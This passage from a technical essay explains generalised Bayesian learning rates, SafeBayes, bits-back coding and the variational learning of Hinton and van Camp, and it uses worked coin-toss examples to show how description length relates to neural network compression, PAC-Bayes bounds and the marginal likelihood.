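With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Suppose the fair coin in the last example gives 55 heads in 100 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. There are ten more heads than tails, so ordinary Bayesian inference favours the 0.8 coin by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Yet both candidate coins are equally wrong, and a fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large more than a third of the time. With η = 0.1, the odds are only 4 to 1.

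A lower rate also gives the good classifier the smaller total in Grünwald and Langford's example. With η = 0.9, its total falls from 7,219 bits to about 6,497, while the lucky classifier's stays at about 7,000.

The right value of η depends on how the model is wrong, so Grünwald and van Ommen learn it from the data with a procedure called SafeBayes. For each η on a grid, SafeBayes goes through the observations in order and, at each step, computes the average log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the generalised posterior. It then chooses the η with the smallest total loss.

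If η were instead chosen to minimize the log loss of the averaged forecasts, it would be close to 1, because the averaged forecasts are the ones that hypercompress. A single hypothesis drawn from the posterior can't do this, since on average its log loss is no lower than that of the best member. With the two coins at equal weights, the random draw has an average loss of 1.32 bits and the mixture 1 bit. A large gap between these losses shows that the posterior is spread over hypotheses that make very different predictions.

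SafeBayes usually chose η near 0.4 in the regression experiments. Its errors were far lower than those of ordinary Bayes on the altered data and only slightly higher on the original data. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes converges on the best member of the model, but the proof assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same outcome. Regression models with normally distributed errors violate that assumption, so the evidence for the method there is experimental.

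### What remains of codes and beliefs

When we choose a single hypothesis, minimising L(H) + η × L(D|H) is the same as minimising L(H)/η + L(D|H). With η = 0.4, each bit of L(H) counts 2.5 times as much as a bit of L(D|H). These longer codewords still satisfy the Kraft inequality, so the result is a valid description, but it is no longer the shortest one.

For averages, the repair breaks the link between codes and predictions. With the two coins at equal weights, the probability of two heads is 0.34. Ordinary Bayes gives the same figure when it predicts one toss at a time, 0.5 × 0.68. With η = 0.5, the second prediction falls to 0.6 and the product to 0.30, so the code length depends on whether the forecaster predicts the tosses singly or in pairs.

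Grünwald and van Ommen also conclude that we can't treat an NML code length as a measure of what a family alone can do, because a universal code can beat every member of the family on average. They propose designing "in-model" codes that can't beat the best member on average. Someone who only wants to compress data has no reason to switch, since the ordinary Bayesian code did that very well, but the shortest code doesn't necessarily give the best regression line.

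A generalised posterior can be read as a belief only in special cases. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that it is an ordinary posterior only if the likelihood^η, summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every hypothesis. A normal distribution with known variance meets this condition. Raising its likelihood to the power η is the same as believing that the variance is 1/η times larger, which a person could sincerely believe. Coin tosses don't meet the condition, because with η = 0.5 the total for one toss is 1.41 for a fair coin and 1.26 for a coin with θ = 0.9.

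McAlinn and Takanashi call the result in such cases a *decision posterior*. It is a rule for distributing one's choice over the hypotheses, and the prior is a default with a penalty for departing from it. The decision posterior's normalising constant can't serve as evidence for comparing models without further assumptions. Probability theory also no longer fixes η at 1, so the analyst has to choose its value.

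Some statisticians would rather find a better model. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that this is often right, but they also want a method for models that are plainly wrong and still contain a good predictor. They object to the strict Bayesian practice of using one posterior for every purpose, which assumes that one's beliefs are right in every respect. In his 1998 thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Grünwald calls a false model "reliable" if it gives a correct impression of its own prediction error. The best distribution in the regression model was reliable in this sense, but the ordinary Bayesian average was not.

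### Choosing the learning rate

Much recent work chooses η so that, for example, a 95 per cent interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. If a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, its 95 per cent interval for the mean will contain the true value only 67 per cent of the time, however many measurements there are. Setting η to 1/4 corrects this exactly. But if the model also estimates a second mean, and assumes the right standard deviation for those measurements, that mean needs η = 1. Jewson notes that a single learning rate η can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

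Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for η that makes the posterior's spread resemble the actual spread of the estimates. In one important version, η is never larger than the value given by an established rule based on matching Fisher information, so the intervals are at least as wide and less likely to miss the true value. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) aims for intervals that contain the target as often as they should, and speeds up the usual resampling test by giving the observations random weights.

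*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tests the effect of errors in η by multiplying a calibrated rate by factors from 1/4 to 4. The lower rates give unnecessarily wide intervals, and the higher ones give intervals that miss the target far too often. The paper's own method has no learning rate. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) shifts and rescales draws from the posterior, and proves that with enough data the corrected draws have the right distribution whatever the value of η.

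A rule can also appear to use the data to choose η when it doesn't. A 2024 proposal is to take the smallest η at which data simulated from the fitted model look sufficiently like the real data. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that in a standard normal regression with a conventional uninformative prior and unknown variance, the outcome of this check depends only on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, so the rule fixes η before anyone sees the data. With 80 observations and three coefficients, it chose η = 0.1, and the 90 per cent prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times too wide and covered 97 to 99 per cent of outcomes.

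Using held-out data avoids this problem. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, treat η as unknown and infer it from calibration data kept separate from the training data. The approach that failed for Grünwald and van Ommen instead set η by how well the averaged forecasts compressed the training data.

Le also cites a 2024 result that the learning rate η hardly affects predictions in large samples. It mattered a great deal in the regression experiments, where the models had up to 50 coefficients for about 100 observations and the posterior was still spread over very different regression lines. Once a posterior has concentrated, η mainly affects the width of the intervals.

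## How description length led to variational learning

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) arrived at the sum of misfit and KL divergence from the prior by counting the bits in a message, more than twenty years before Bissiri and colleagues defended the posterior as the minimiser of that sum. Hinton and van Camp wanted to train a neural network that had more weights than training examples. They worked out how many bits it would take to send the trained weights to someone else, and trained the network to keep that number low. Their method is an early form of *variational inference*, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest distribution from a more manageable family.

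### Getting the bits back

For eight heads in ten tosses, the shortest two-part message named the 0.75 coin and took 9.32 bits, one bit more than the code that averages over the three coins. Naming the 0.5 coin took 11.00 bits, and naming the 0.9 coin took 9.86. But a sender who has other data to transmit, such as a compressed file whose bits look random, can use the choice of coin to convey some of that data.

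Suppose the sender chooses between the 0.75 and 0.9 coins by looking at the next bit of the file. If it is 0, the sender names the 0.75 coin, and if it is 1, the 0.9 coin. The receiver decodes the coin and then the tosses. A receiver who knows the rule can also recover the bit of the file from the choice of coin. The message takes 9.59 bits on average, but one of them also delivers a bit of the file, so the tosses themselves take only 8.59.

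*Bits-back coding* does this with the whole posterior.

1. The sender computes the posterior from the tosses, which is 0.156, 0.500 and 0.344 for the three coins.
2. The sender takes a code designed for those probabilities and uses it to decode the next few bits of the file, as if they were an encoded coin. Since the bits are random, each coin comes up with its posterior probability p, and uses up −log₂ p bits of the file.
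3. The sender transmits the codeword for that coin, followed by the tosses encoded with its probabilities.
4. The receiver decodes the coin and then the tosses.
5. The receiver computes the same posterior from the tosses and encodes the coin with the posterior's code. This gives back the bits of the file that the sender used in step 2.

The average message length is 0.156 × 11.00 + 0.500 × 9.32 + 0.344 × 9.86 = 9.77 bits. The three coins return 2.68, 1.00 and 1.54 bits, or 1.45 on average, which is the entropy of the posterior. The net length is 8.32 bits, exactly −log₂ of the marginal likelihood. Naming the fair coin makes the message longer but also carries more of the file, and the net length is the same for every coin, since 11.00 − 2.68, 9.32 − 1.00 and 9.86 − 1.54 all equal 8.32.

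A sender with nothing else to transmit has no use for the returned bits, so the message takes the full 9.77 bits. If there are many data sets to send, the sender can use the encoded message for one as the random bits for the next, and needs extra bits only at the start. A hundred sets of tosses like this one take about 8.33 bits each.

The sender can state a real-valued parameter as precisely as they like. Suppose a coin's θ has a uniform prior, and the sender draws θ from the posterior after the same ten tosses. Stating θ to 20 binary places takes 20 bits, of which the receiver recovers 18.92 on average. Stating it to 30 places takes 30 bits, of which the receiver recovers 28.92. Either way, θ takes a net 1.08 bits. The tosses take another 7.87 bits on average, so the total is the 8.95 bits given by the marginal likelihood, with nothing lost to rounding. Valpola (2000), in *Bits-back argument*,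 shows that minimum message length coding is the special case in which the sender draws θ uniformly from the interval that one rounded value stands for. For ten tosses, that interval was 0.46 wide, and −log₂ 0.46 gives the 1.12 bits that the Wallace–Freeman code used for θ.

### When nobody can compute the posterior

A neural network's posterior is a distribution over every possible setting of its weights, and computing it exactly is hopeless for all but tiny networks. But the scheme doesn't need the exact posterior. The sender can draw the hypothesis from any distribution q that the receiver will be able to reconstruct. The net cost is then

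(average of L(H) + L(D|H) over q) − (entropy of q).

This quantity is the *variational free energy*. To see how it compares with the ideal code, recall that L(H) + L(D|H) is −log₂ P(H|D) − log₂ P(D). The term −log₂ P(D) doesn't depend on H, so it comes out of the average, and the net cost becomes

−log₂ P(D) + Σ q(H) log₂ [q(H) / P(H|D)].

The sum is the KL divergence of q from the posterior, measured in bits. It is zero when q is the posterior and positive otherwise.

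| How the sender picks the coin | Average message | Bits returned | Net cost | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the posterior | 9.77 | 1.45 | 8.32 | 0 |
| 0.75 or 0.9 with equal chances | 9.59 | 1.00 | 8.59 | 0.27 |
| Always 0.75 | 9.32 | 0 | 9.32 | 1.00 |

Two-part MDL is the last row, a q that puts all its probability on one hypothesis.

Since −log₂ P(D) is the same for every q, the q with the smallest free energy is also the closest to the posterior, and finding it requires neither the posterior nor the marginal likelihood. The free energy also equals the average length of the data under q plus the KL divergence of q from the *prior*. For the middle row, the two terms are 7.59 bits and 1 bit. Bissiri and colleagues used this sum, and training a network on it means minimising the network's errors plus the information in its weights.

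### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of all the training cases, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the difference between its output and the correct output for each case. If the sender codes both the weights and the differences using Gaussian distributions of fixed width, minimizing the total length means minimizing the sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. Penalizing squared weights in this way is called *weight decay*, a standard way to limit overfitting, so weight decay is a crude form of MDL.

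In 1992 Hinton and Steven Nowlan had refined it by coding the weights with a mixture of bell curves that adapted to them during training. Both versions base a weight's code length on its density under the prior and ignore how precisely the receiver needs to know the weight. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may work nearly as well with rough values for many of its weights.

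Their remedy was to train a distribution for each weight, a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, and to count the returned bits. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the weight's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the net cost in nats is the KL divergence

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² − σ₀² + (μ − μ₀)²] / 2σ₀².

With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.79 bits to the message. If its standard deviation is 0.8, it adds 0.24 bits, and a weight whose distribution is the same as the prior adds none. But noise in the weights makes the outputs less accurate, which lengthens the second part of the message. Training therefore makes a weight precise only if the precision saves more bits on the outputs than it adds for the weight. In a 2013 lecture, *The Origin of Variational Bayes*, Hinton explained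 that unimportant weights end up with large variances, so choosing their values takes many random bits, and the receiver recovers all of them.

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected squared error exactly for a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs, using a lookup table for the effect of noise on each hidden unit. They tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, and they deliberately trained it on only 105 molecules, keeping 420 for testing. The results table gives the network's squared error on the test molecules as a fraction of the error from always guessing their mean effectiveness.

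| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Same network, no penalty on the weights | 0.967 |
| Weight decay, with the penalty chosen on part of the training data | 0.317 |
| Noisy weights, with a mixture of five bell curves as the prior | 0.286 |

The noisy-weights figure comes from the lowest-cost run of five. The method clearly prevented overfitting, but its advantage over weight decay was small. Linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients reached 0.291, although Hinton and van Camp had tuned that penalty on the test data. They had tried only one task and called the results preliminary.

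They also found that if they counted the full description length of the weights from the start of training, all the weights quickly became equal, and the network ignored its inputs and always predicted the mean. They avoided this by counting only a twentieth of that length at first and raising the fraction in steps. Yet the network that ignored its inputs had the shortest total description of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

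A rough calculation shows why the useless network was hard to beat. Cutting the average squared training error to a quarter saves ½ log₂ 4, or one bit, per training case, which is 105 bits in all. A network that does this shortens the total description only if its 521 weights add less than about 0.2 bits each on average. The code may also have overstated the description length of the useful networks. It treats the noise in each weight as independent, and Hinton and van Camp note that it overstates the information in the weights when their noise is correlated. Its length exceeds that of the ideal code by the KL divergence, and this excess may differ between a good network and a useless one.

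### Autoencoders and compressors

Soon afterwards, Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* applied the argument to the activity of hidden units. An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks, one that turns an input into a short code and one that reconstructs the input from the code. The message for each input consists of the code and the reconstruction error. If two codes are equally good, choosing between them at random saves a bit. The message is shortest when the code is drawn from the posterior over codes, but with many hidden units working together there are far too many codes to consider. Hinton and Zemel instead used a simpler distribution supplied by the first network, which made the message longer but the calculation feasible.

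They tested this on small images of curves. An autoencoder with four groups of six units, which picked one unit from each group, needed about 18 bits for the reconstruction error and 7 for the code. One that picked a single unit out of 24 needed 36 bits for the error and 4 for the code. These figures leave out the bits needed to send the second network's weights, which they treated as negligible given enough data.

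The variational autoencoder, introduced in 2013, trains a similar pair of networks by minimising the same free energy. It usually draws its codes from Gaussian distributions and, like Hinton and Zemel's version, doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights.

The method was slow to catch on for weights because the calculations were too hard for most networks. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), replaced them with random sampling, which works for nearly any network. He trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights to identify phonemes. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 27.1 per cent, and learning a mean and variance for every weight lowered it to 23.8 per cent. The weights took an average of 0.53 bits each. Including the weights, encoding the training labels took 28.6 per cent of the bits that a uniform code would need. Codes of this kind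 turned out to compress much less well with deeper networks.

In the 1990s, Brendan Frey and Hinton turned bits-back coding from a thought experiment into a working compression scheme. It became more widely used after a 2019 paper in which James Townsend and colleagues combined it with *asymmetric numeral systems*, a coding method that decodes the last item encoded first. This suits bits-back coding because the receiver has to undo the sender's steps in reverse order. Hurwitz and colleagues describe variational autoencoders with bits-back coding as one of the two main neural approaches to lossless compression. The other predicts each symbol from those before it, as language models do.

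*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) compresses images with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The compressor encodes a standard set of small pictures in 2.37 bits per colour value. The best earlier method in the comparison needed 2.71, and FLIF, a conventional image format, needed 4.14. The 2.37 figure is an average over the whole set, and a single picture takes more bits per value because of the bits needed at the start. *Proteus* (2026), a paper on compressing laser scans, describes the same problem, which limits bits-back coding to large collections unless something else supplies those initial bits.

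Other uses need no neural network. The order of the items in a set carries no information, so a sender can choose the order to carry other data. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) applies this to search indexes, which store sets of identification numbers. Listing a thousand items from a collection of a million takes about 19.9 bits per item, and choosing among the 1,000! possible orders recovers about 8.5 of those bits. *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) lists shuffle coding, a general method for unordered data, as the state of the art.

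Language models offer a similar freedom, because some ways of storing their weights allow a matrix to be rotated without changing what the model computes. According to *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), using the choice of rotation to encode data reduces storage by up to 5 to 7 per cent.

Bits-back lengths are also useful in training when nobody sends a message. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025) treats the KL divergence of each number in a variational autoencoder's code as a bit rate. The method trains the autoencoder under a constraint, then converts it, without further training, into one whose codes come from a finite list.

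### What each reading adds

The free energy is a code length, and it also measures how far q is from the posterior. In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) compare what can be learned from each interpretation, drawing on their experience of building models with variational learning. They credit Wallace's 1990 paper with the coding scheme, and Hinton and van Camp only with its name.

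In coding terms, the KL divergence of q from the posterior is the number of wasted bits, which gives variational learning a reason to minimise it. A Bayesian who has to report q in place of the posterior and will be scored by log loss should instead minimise the divergence of the posterior from q. If q always picks the 0.75 coin, its divergence from the posterior is 1 bit, but the posterior's divergence from q is infinite, because q rules out two coins that may be the right one. Honkela and Valpola therefore find the variational choice "somewhat ad hoc" from a purely Bayesian point of view. The coding argument justifies the choice for someone who wants a short message, but not for someone who wants to know how uncertain to be. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, warn that the method generally underestimates the variance of the posterior because of this objective.

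The coding view also divides the total code length among the parts of the model, which explains why some weights are not worth keeping. If a weight takes more bits to encode than it saves on the data, it will drift towards its prior, where it takes no bits to encode and has no useful effect. Honkela and Valpola decide whether to prune a part of a model by setting its value to zero and checking the code length. They remove it even if the length rises slightly, because more training of the rest of the model could probably make up for the loss. Graves removed weights whose distributions gave a high enough density to zero, which tended to be the ones that took few bits to encode. After he removed 78 per cent of the weights and retrained the network, its error rate was 23.3 per cent, slightly better than before.

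Code lengths can also help diagnose problems in a model. Honkela and Valpola's model, in which a few hidden sources produced the data through a layer of intermediate nodes, performed unexpectedly badly. The code lengths showed that several intermediate nodes were using about as many bits as the sources. These nodes had in effect become sources themselves, which made the model much closer to linear than intended. Restraining them early in training gave better sources and a shorter code.

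In another experiment, they mixed three signals into 400 observations of 300 variables, most of which were pure noise, and started two algorithms at the correct answer. FastICA, a standard algorithm that looks for signals with extreme values, drifted away to signals made up mostly of isolated spikes, whose correlations with the true signals were below 0.3. The bits-back method stayed close, with correlations of 0.86, 0.66 and 0.94. Under that method, a signal that explains only one observation takes as many bits to describe as it saves. Since both algorithms began at the correct answer, the test shows which objective has a solution near it, but doesn't show that the bits-back method would have found that solution from another starting point.

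On recordings of magnetic fields from the brain, however, both methods produced spurious bumps, signals that are active for a short time and then stop. The bits-back method was working as intended, because the model ignored time and a bump that covers many consecutive measurements does shorten the description. More data doesn't remove the bumps. Removing them requires a model of how the signals change over time, so short code lengths are no better a guide here than in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression.

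The Bayesian view, in return, gives a reason to prefer short codes. Honkela and Valpola remark that the world isn't simple to describe, and suggest that simplicity is useful because our knowledge is limited. Bayesian theory also connects inference to decisions and their losses. Because the free energy is never less than −ln P(D), its negative is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and people use this bound to compare models. Blei and colleagues caution that this sometimes works but has no theoretical justification. The bound falls short by a KL divergence that differs between models, so the comparison can mislead, as may have happened with Hinton and van Camp's useless network.

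### The same objective without codes

Physicists had long used the free energy, without any need for codes, to approximate systems too complicated to solve. The physics lecture notes *The variational method* derive the relevant bound, the Feynman–Bogoliubov inequality, in a few lines. The method replaces the real system with a simpler trial system. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the free energy calculated from the trial system can't be lower than the true one. Physicists then adjust the trial system to make this estimate as low as possible.

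In coding terms, each hypothesis is a possible state of the system, and its energy is the length of its two-part message. The entropy is then the number of bits returned, and the free energy is the net message length.

Variational methods from physics reached neural networks before those based on description length. Graves writes that variational inference for neural networks began in MDL form, but Blei and colleagues trace it back to a 1987 paper by Peterson and Anderson. That paper drew on statistical mechanics, and they say it contains arguably the first variational procedure for a particular model. They describe Hinton and van Camp's work as parallel but separate. Blei and colleagues use only probabilities in their own derivation. MacKay's *Developments in Probabilistic Modelling with Neural Networks* (1995) likewise introduces the method as a way to approximate the posterior by minimising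 a free energy.

The Toronto group also drew on physics. Hinton and van Camp used a result from statistical mechanics to calculate the description length of weights under a mixture of Gaussians, and Hinton and Zemel named Helmholtz free energy in the title of their paper. It is therefore wrong to claim that only the coding view could have produced variational learning.

Hinton and van Camp's own writing gives good support to the narrower claim that description length led to their method. The 1992 penalty was in effect a MAP method, and it ignored the precision of the weights. Working out how many bits a receiver would need exposed this omission, and accounting for the returned bits gave the net number of bits needed for each weight. Someone thinking in probabilities could have noticed the same omission, since a density must be multiplied by a width to give a probability, and MacKay had already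 studied in 1992 how small changes in a trained network's weights affect its outputs. But he approximated the posterior after training, while Hinton and van Camp made the precision of each weight part of what the network learns.

The inequality from physics proves that a certain quantity can't fall below −log₂ P(D), but it doesn't provide a procedure for sending the data in that many bits. The image and index compressors of 2025 depend on such a procedure, including the step in which the receiver recovers the random choices.

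## Measuring neural networks by how well they compress their data

Hinton and van Camp's network had 521 weights and 105 training examples. Modern image classifiers often have millions of weights and tens of thousands of examples, and by 2017 researchers had shown that such networks can learn random labels with no training errors. The same networks usually predict well when they train on true labels, although one would expect a network that can memorise random labels to predict badly.

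Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, asked how many bits such networks save. Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the labels take 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10.

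### Three codes for the same labels

| How Alice sends the labels | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, weights compressed for storage | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, few adjustable numbers | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
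| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. In the fourth row, training can move the network only within a random slice of the space of weights. The slice has 290 dimensions for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, and Alice sends one 32-bit number for each. The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's, with a bell curve for every weight and credit for the returned bits. (The paper's text gives slightly different variational results from its table, including 24.1 kilobits for MNIST.)

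In the prequential code, Alice first sends the labels of one block of images without using a model. She and Bob then each train a network on that block with the same random seed, so their networks are identical. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next block's labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Alice never has to send any weights, because Bob can train every network himself, including the final one.

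With the prequential code, the most accurate networks in the table also give the shortest messages, at 0.07 bits per label for MNIST and 0.91 for CIFAR-10. The first two kinds of two-part code suggest instead that accurate networks compress very poorly. The variational code does compress the labels, but the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and predicted CIFAR-10 badly.

In classical models that meet strong assumptions, the choice of code hardly matters, because the two-part, Bayesian and prequential lengths all exceed the unavoidable noise by (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. Neural networks violate the assumption that different parameter values give different distributions. Blier and Ollivier also trained their networks with methods such as early stopping instead of maximum likelihood.

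The variational code may be long because independent bell curves approximate the posterior badly, or because the training didn't find the best ones. Or the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier tried several priors with similar results and left the question open.

Their prequential code is neither a Bayesian mixture over weights nor an NML code. Its total length changes if the network is retrained on the images in a different order, while a mixture's total length would stay the same. The purely Bayesian counterpart is the marginal likelihood of the labels given the images, under a prior on the weights, but nobody can compute it for a network of this size.

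The prequential result shows that a large number of weights doesn't prevent compression. It doesn't explain why the networks predict well, because the code is short only if they predict well after each block. The catch-up phenomenon also occurs here. After 1,000 images, the best CIFAR-10 network encoded new labels in fewer than the 3.32 bits each that a uniform code uses, but its total code length didn't drop below the uniform code's until 5,000 images.

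Code length resolves the puzzle of random labels, because no code is likely to shorten them by more than a few bits, however large the network. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational objective, the code length settled at the length needed to send the labels without a model, and the weights carried no information. The same collapse was a problem for Hinton and van Camp, but it is the correct result for random labels. With true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights.

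### From a code length to an error rate

A classifier with few training errors may be a bad one that got lucky. *PAC* bounds, short for "probably approximately correct", limit how bad it can be. Suppose someone assigns a codeword of L(h) bits to each classifier h before seeing the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list satisfies

error on new data ≤ error in training + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

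The proof sets each classifier's limit so that the probability of breaking it is at most δ × 2^(−L(h)). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limits hold for all the classifiers at once, including the one that training produces. Grünwald and Langford's rule that avoided the lucky bad classifier has the same form.

The bound is useful only for short codes. The 290-number network for MNIST takes 9,280 bits, which puts its bound 23 percentage points above its training error at δ = 0.05. The storage-compressed network takes 400 kilobits, which puts its bound 152 points above its training error. Error can't exceed 100%, so the second bound gives no information.

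*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the single classifier with a distribution Q over classifiers. With a prior π fixed before the data, and again with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on new data ≤ average error in training + √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n],

where both averages are over classifiers drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖π) is the KL divergence of Q from π. By the bits-back argument, this divergence is the net length of a message that sends one such classifier. If Q always picks the same classifier, it equals L(h) ln 2, and the earlier bound returns with a slightly larger confidence term.

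π and Q need not represent beliefs. The guarantee holds for any π chosen in advance, though a poor choice makes the bound useless. A Bayesian who trusts the model and prior can calculate the expected error from the posterior, without adding a margin.

The two readings come closest when a classifier's predictions are certain and Q is the exact posterior. The likelihood of a classifier is then 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise, so the marginal likelihood is the fraction of classifiers, weighted by the prior, that fit the data. Suppose one in 2^1,000 random settings of a network's weights fits 10,000 yes-or-no labels. A Bayesian mixture code then sends those labels in 1,000 bits. For classifiers with no training errors, a sharper version of the bound limits their average error on new data to about 7 per cent. For random labels, the fraction will be around 2^(−10,000) and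 the bound is 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that a bound of this kind rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It also correctly ranked CIFAR-10 as harder than a set of clothing images, and the clothing images as harder than MNIST. Many competing measures, which are computed from the trained weights, did much worse. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 changed one measure, based on the size of the weights, from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, but barely changed the test error.

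Zhang and Louis also criticised the PAC-Bayes bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by heavily compressing a trained network. These bounds were the tightest available, but Zhang and Louis found that the KL term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, while the compressed network's training error was large and came to match its test error. Much of the tightness therefore came from measuring the error of a network that was worse than the original. The bounds are still valid for the compressed network, but they do little to explain why the original predicts well.

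Zhang and Louis computed the marginal-likelihood bound with a Gaussian process, a standard approximation for very wide networks, so it can't capture the effect of the optimiser or of features that a network learns in training. They present the bound as a calibration tool.

### Does the marginal likelihood predict generalisation?

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas people using it to choose between trained models usually want to know how well the posterior will predict new data. The prequential identity links the two, but the marginal likelihood gives the first prediction as much weight as the last.

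Their clearest example uses curves made of sine and cosine waves. They drew a curve with nine frequencies, measured it at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and compared a model with three frequencies to one with nine. Both models had a prior of standard deviation 1 on every coefficient. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, giving odds of more than ten billion to one for the small model. But the large model predicted better from about the fiftieth point onwards, even though the marginal likelihood took 297 points to favour it.

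This is the same catch-up phenomenon that appeared with Wilde's novel. The true coefficients had a standard deviation of 1/d² at frequency d, and a nine-frequency model with that prior did well at every sample size, so a Bayesian can fairly blame the original prior. Lotfi and colleagues answer that even with a reasonable prior, the marginal likelihood would still measure the prior.

Their partial remedy, the *conditional marginal likelihood*, scores only the later predictions, in this example those after the first 85 points. This is the code length when Bob already has the first 85 measurements and Alice sends the other 15. Both scores are code lengths of Bayesian mixtures, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to measure, not on whether one thinks in terms of codes or beliefs.

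They then tested 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 kinds of object. When the prior held the weights close to zero, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With looser priors the correlation turned negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood stayed positively correlated with accuracy throughout, apart from some very large networks that were accurate but overconfident.

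Some of this failure comes from how the marginal likelihood was estimated. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which counts only one peak of the posterior, as Schwarz did when he derived BIC. If a posterior has ten equally good peaks, the approximation includes only a tenth of the marginal likelihood and makes the code 3.3 bits too long, and a network's posterior may have an enormous number of peaks. The wave example does not have this problem. The test is therefore strong evidence against using the Laplace approximation to choose networks, but weaker evidence against using the marginal likelihood itself.

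One of their theoretical arguments is less convincing. They split the log marginal likelihood into the average fit of individual posterior draws and a KL penalty, and infer that it leaves out the benefit of averaging predictions over different solutions. But by the prequential identity, the log marginal likelihood is the total log score of the averaged predictions, each made from the earlier data, so it already includes any such benefit on the training data.

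They also show that tuning a prior to maximise the marginal likelihood can overfit. When they let a small neural network set the mean of a Gaussian process, the tuned model made confident but wrong predictions away from the data. Counting bits helps here because Bob can't use a code tuned to the data until Alice sends him the tuned values, which adds to the length of the message. A Bayesian who put a prior on those values and averaged over them would account for the same bits.

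Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, had already shown that the log marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation that averages over every way of leaving out p observations, for every p. This average includes cases where the model has almost no data to learn from, whereas ordinary cross-validation leaves out only a small part of the data.

Later writers have mostly treated the choice of criterion as a matter of purpose. ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a direct response to Lotfi and colleagues, concludes that the right criterion depends on the context and goals of the task. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, notes that Occam's razor is ambiguous once there are several data points and objectives. According to *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), the marginal likelihood penalises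 complexity as defined by the prior, and that definition may not suit the task. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026), which studies linear models that fit their training data exactly, still recommends the marginal likelihood for comparing models and averaging their predictions.

### Counting volume instead of parameters

The Laplace approximation penalises a network for every weight, even one that has no effect on the output. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures the volume of weight settings that work nearly as well as the best one. The two-part code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* is based on this volume.

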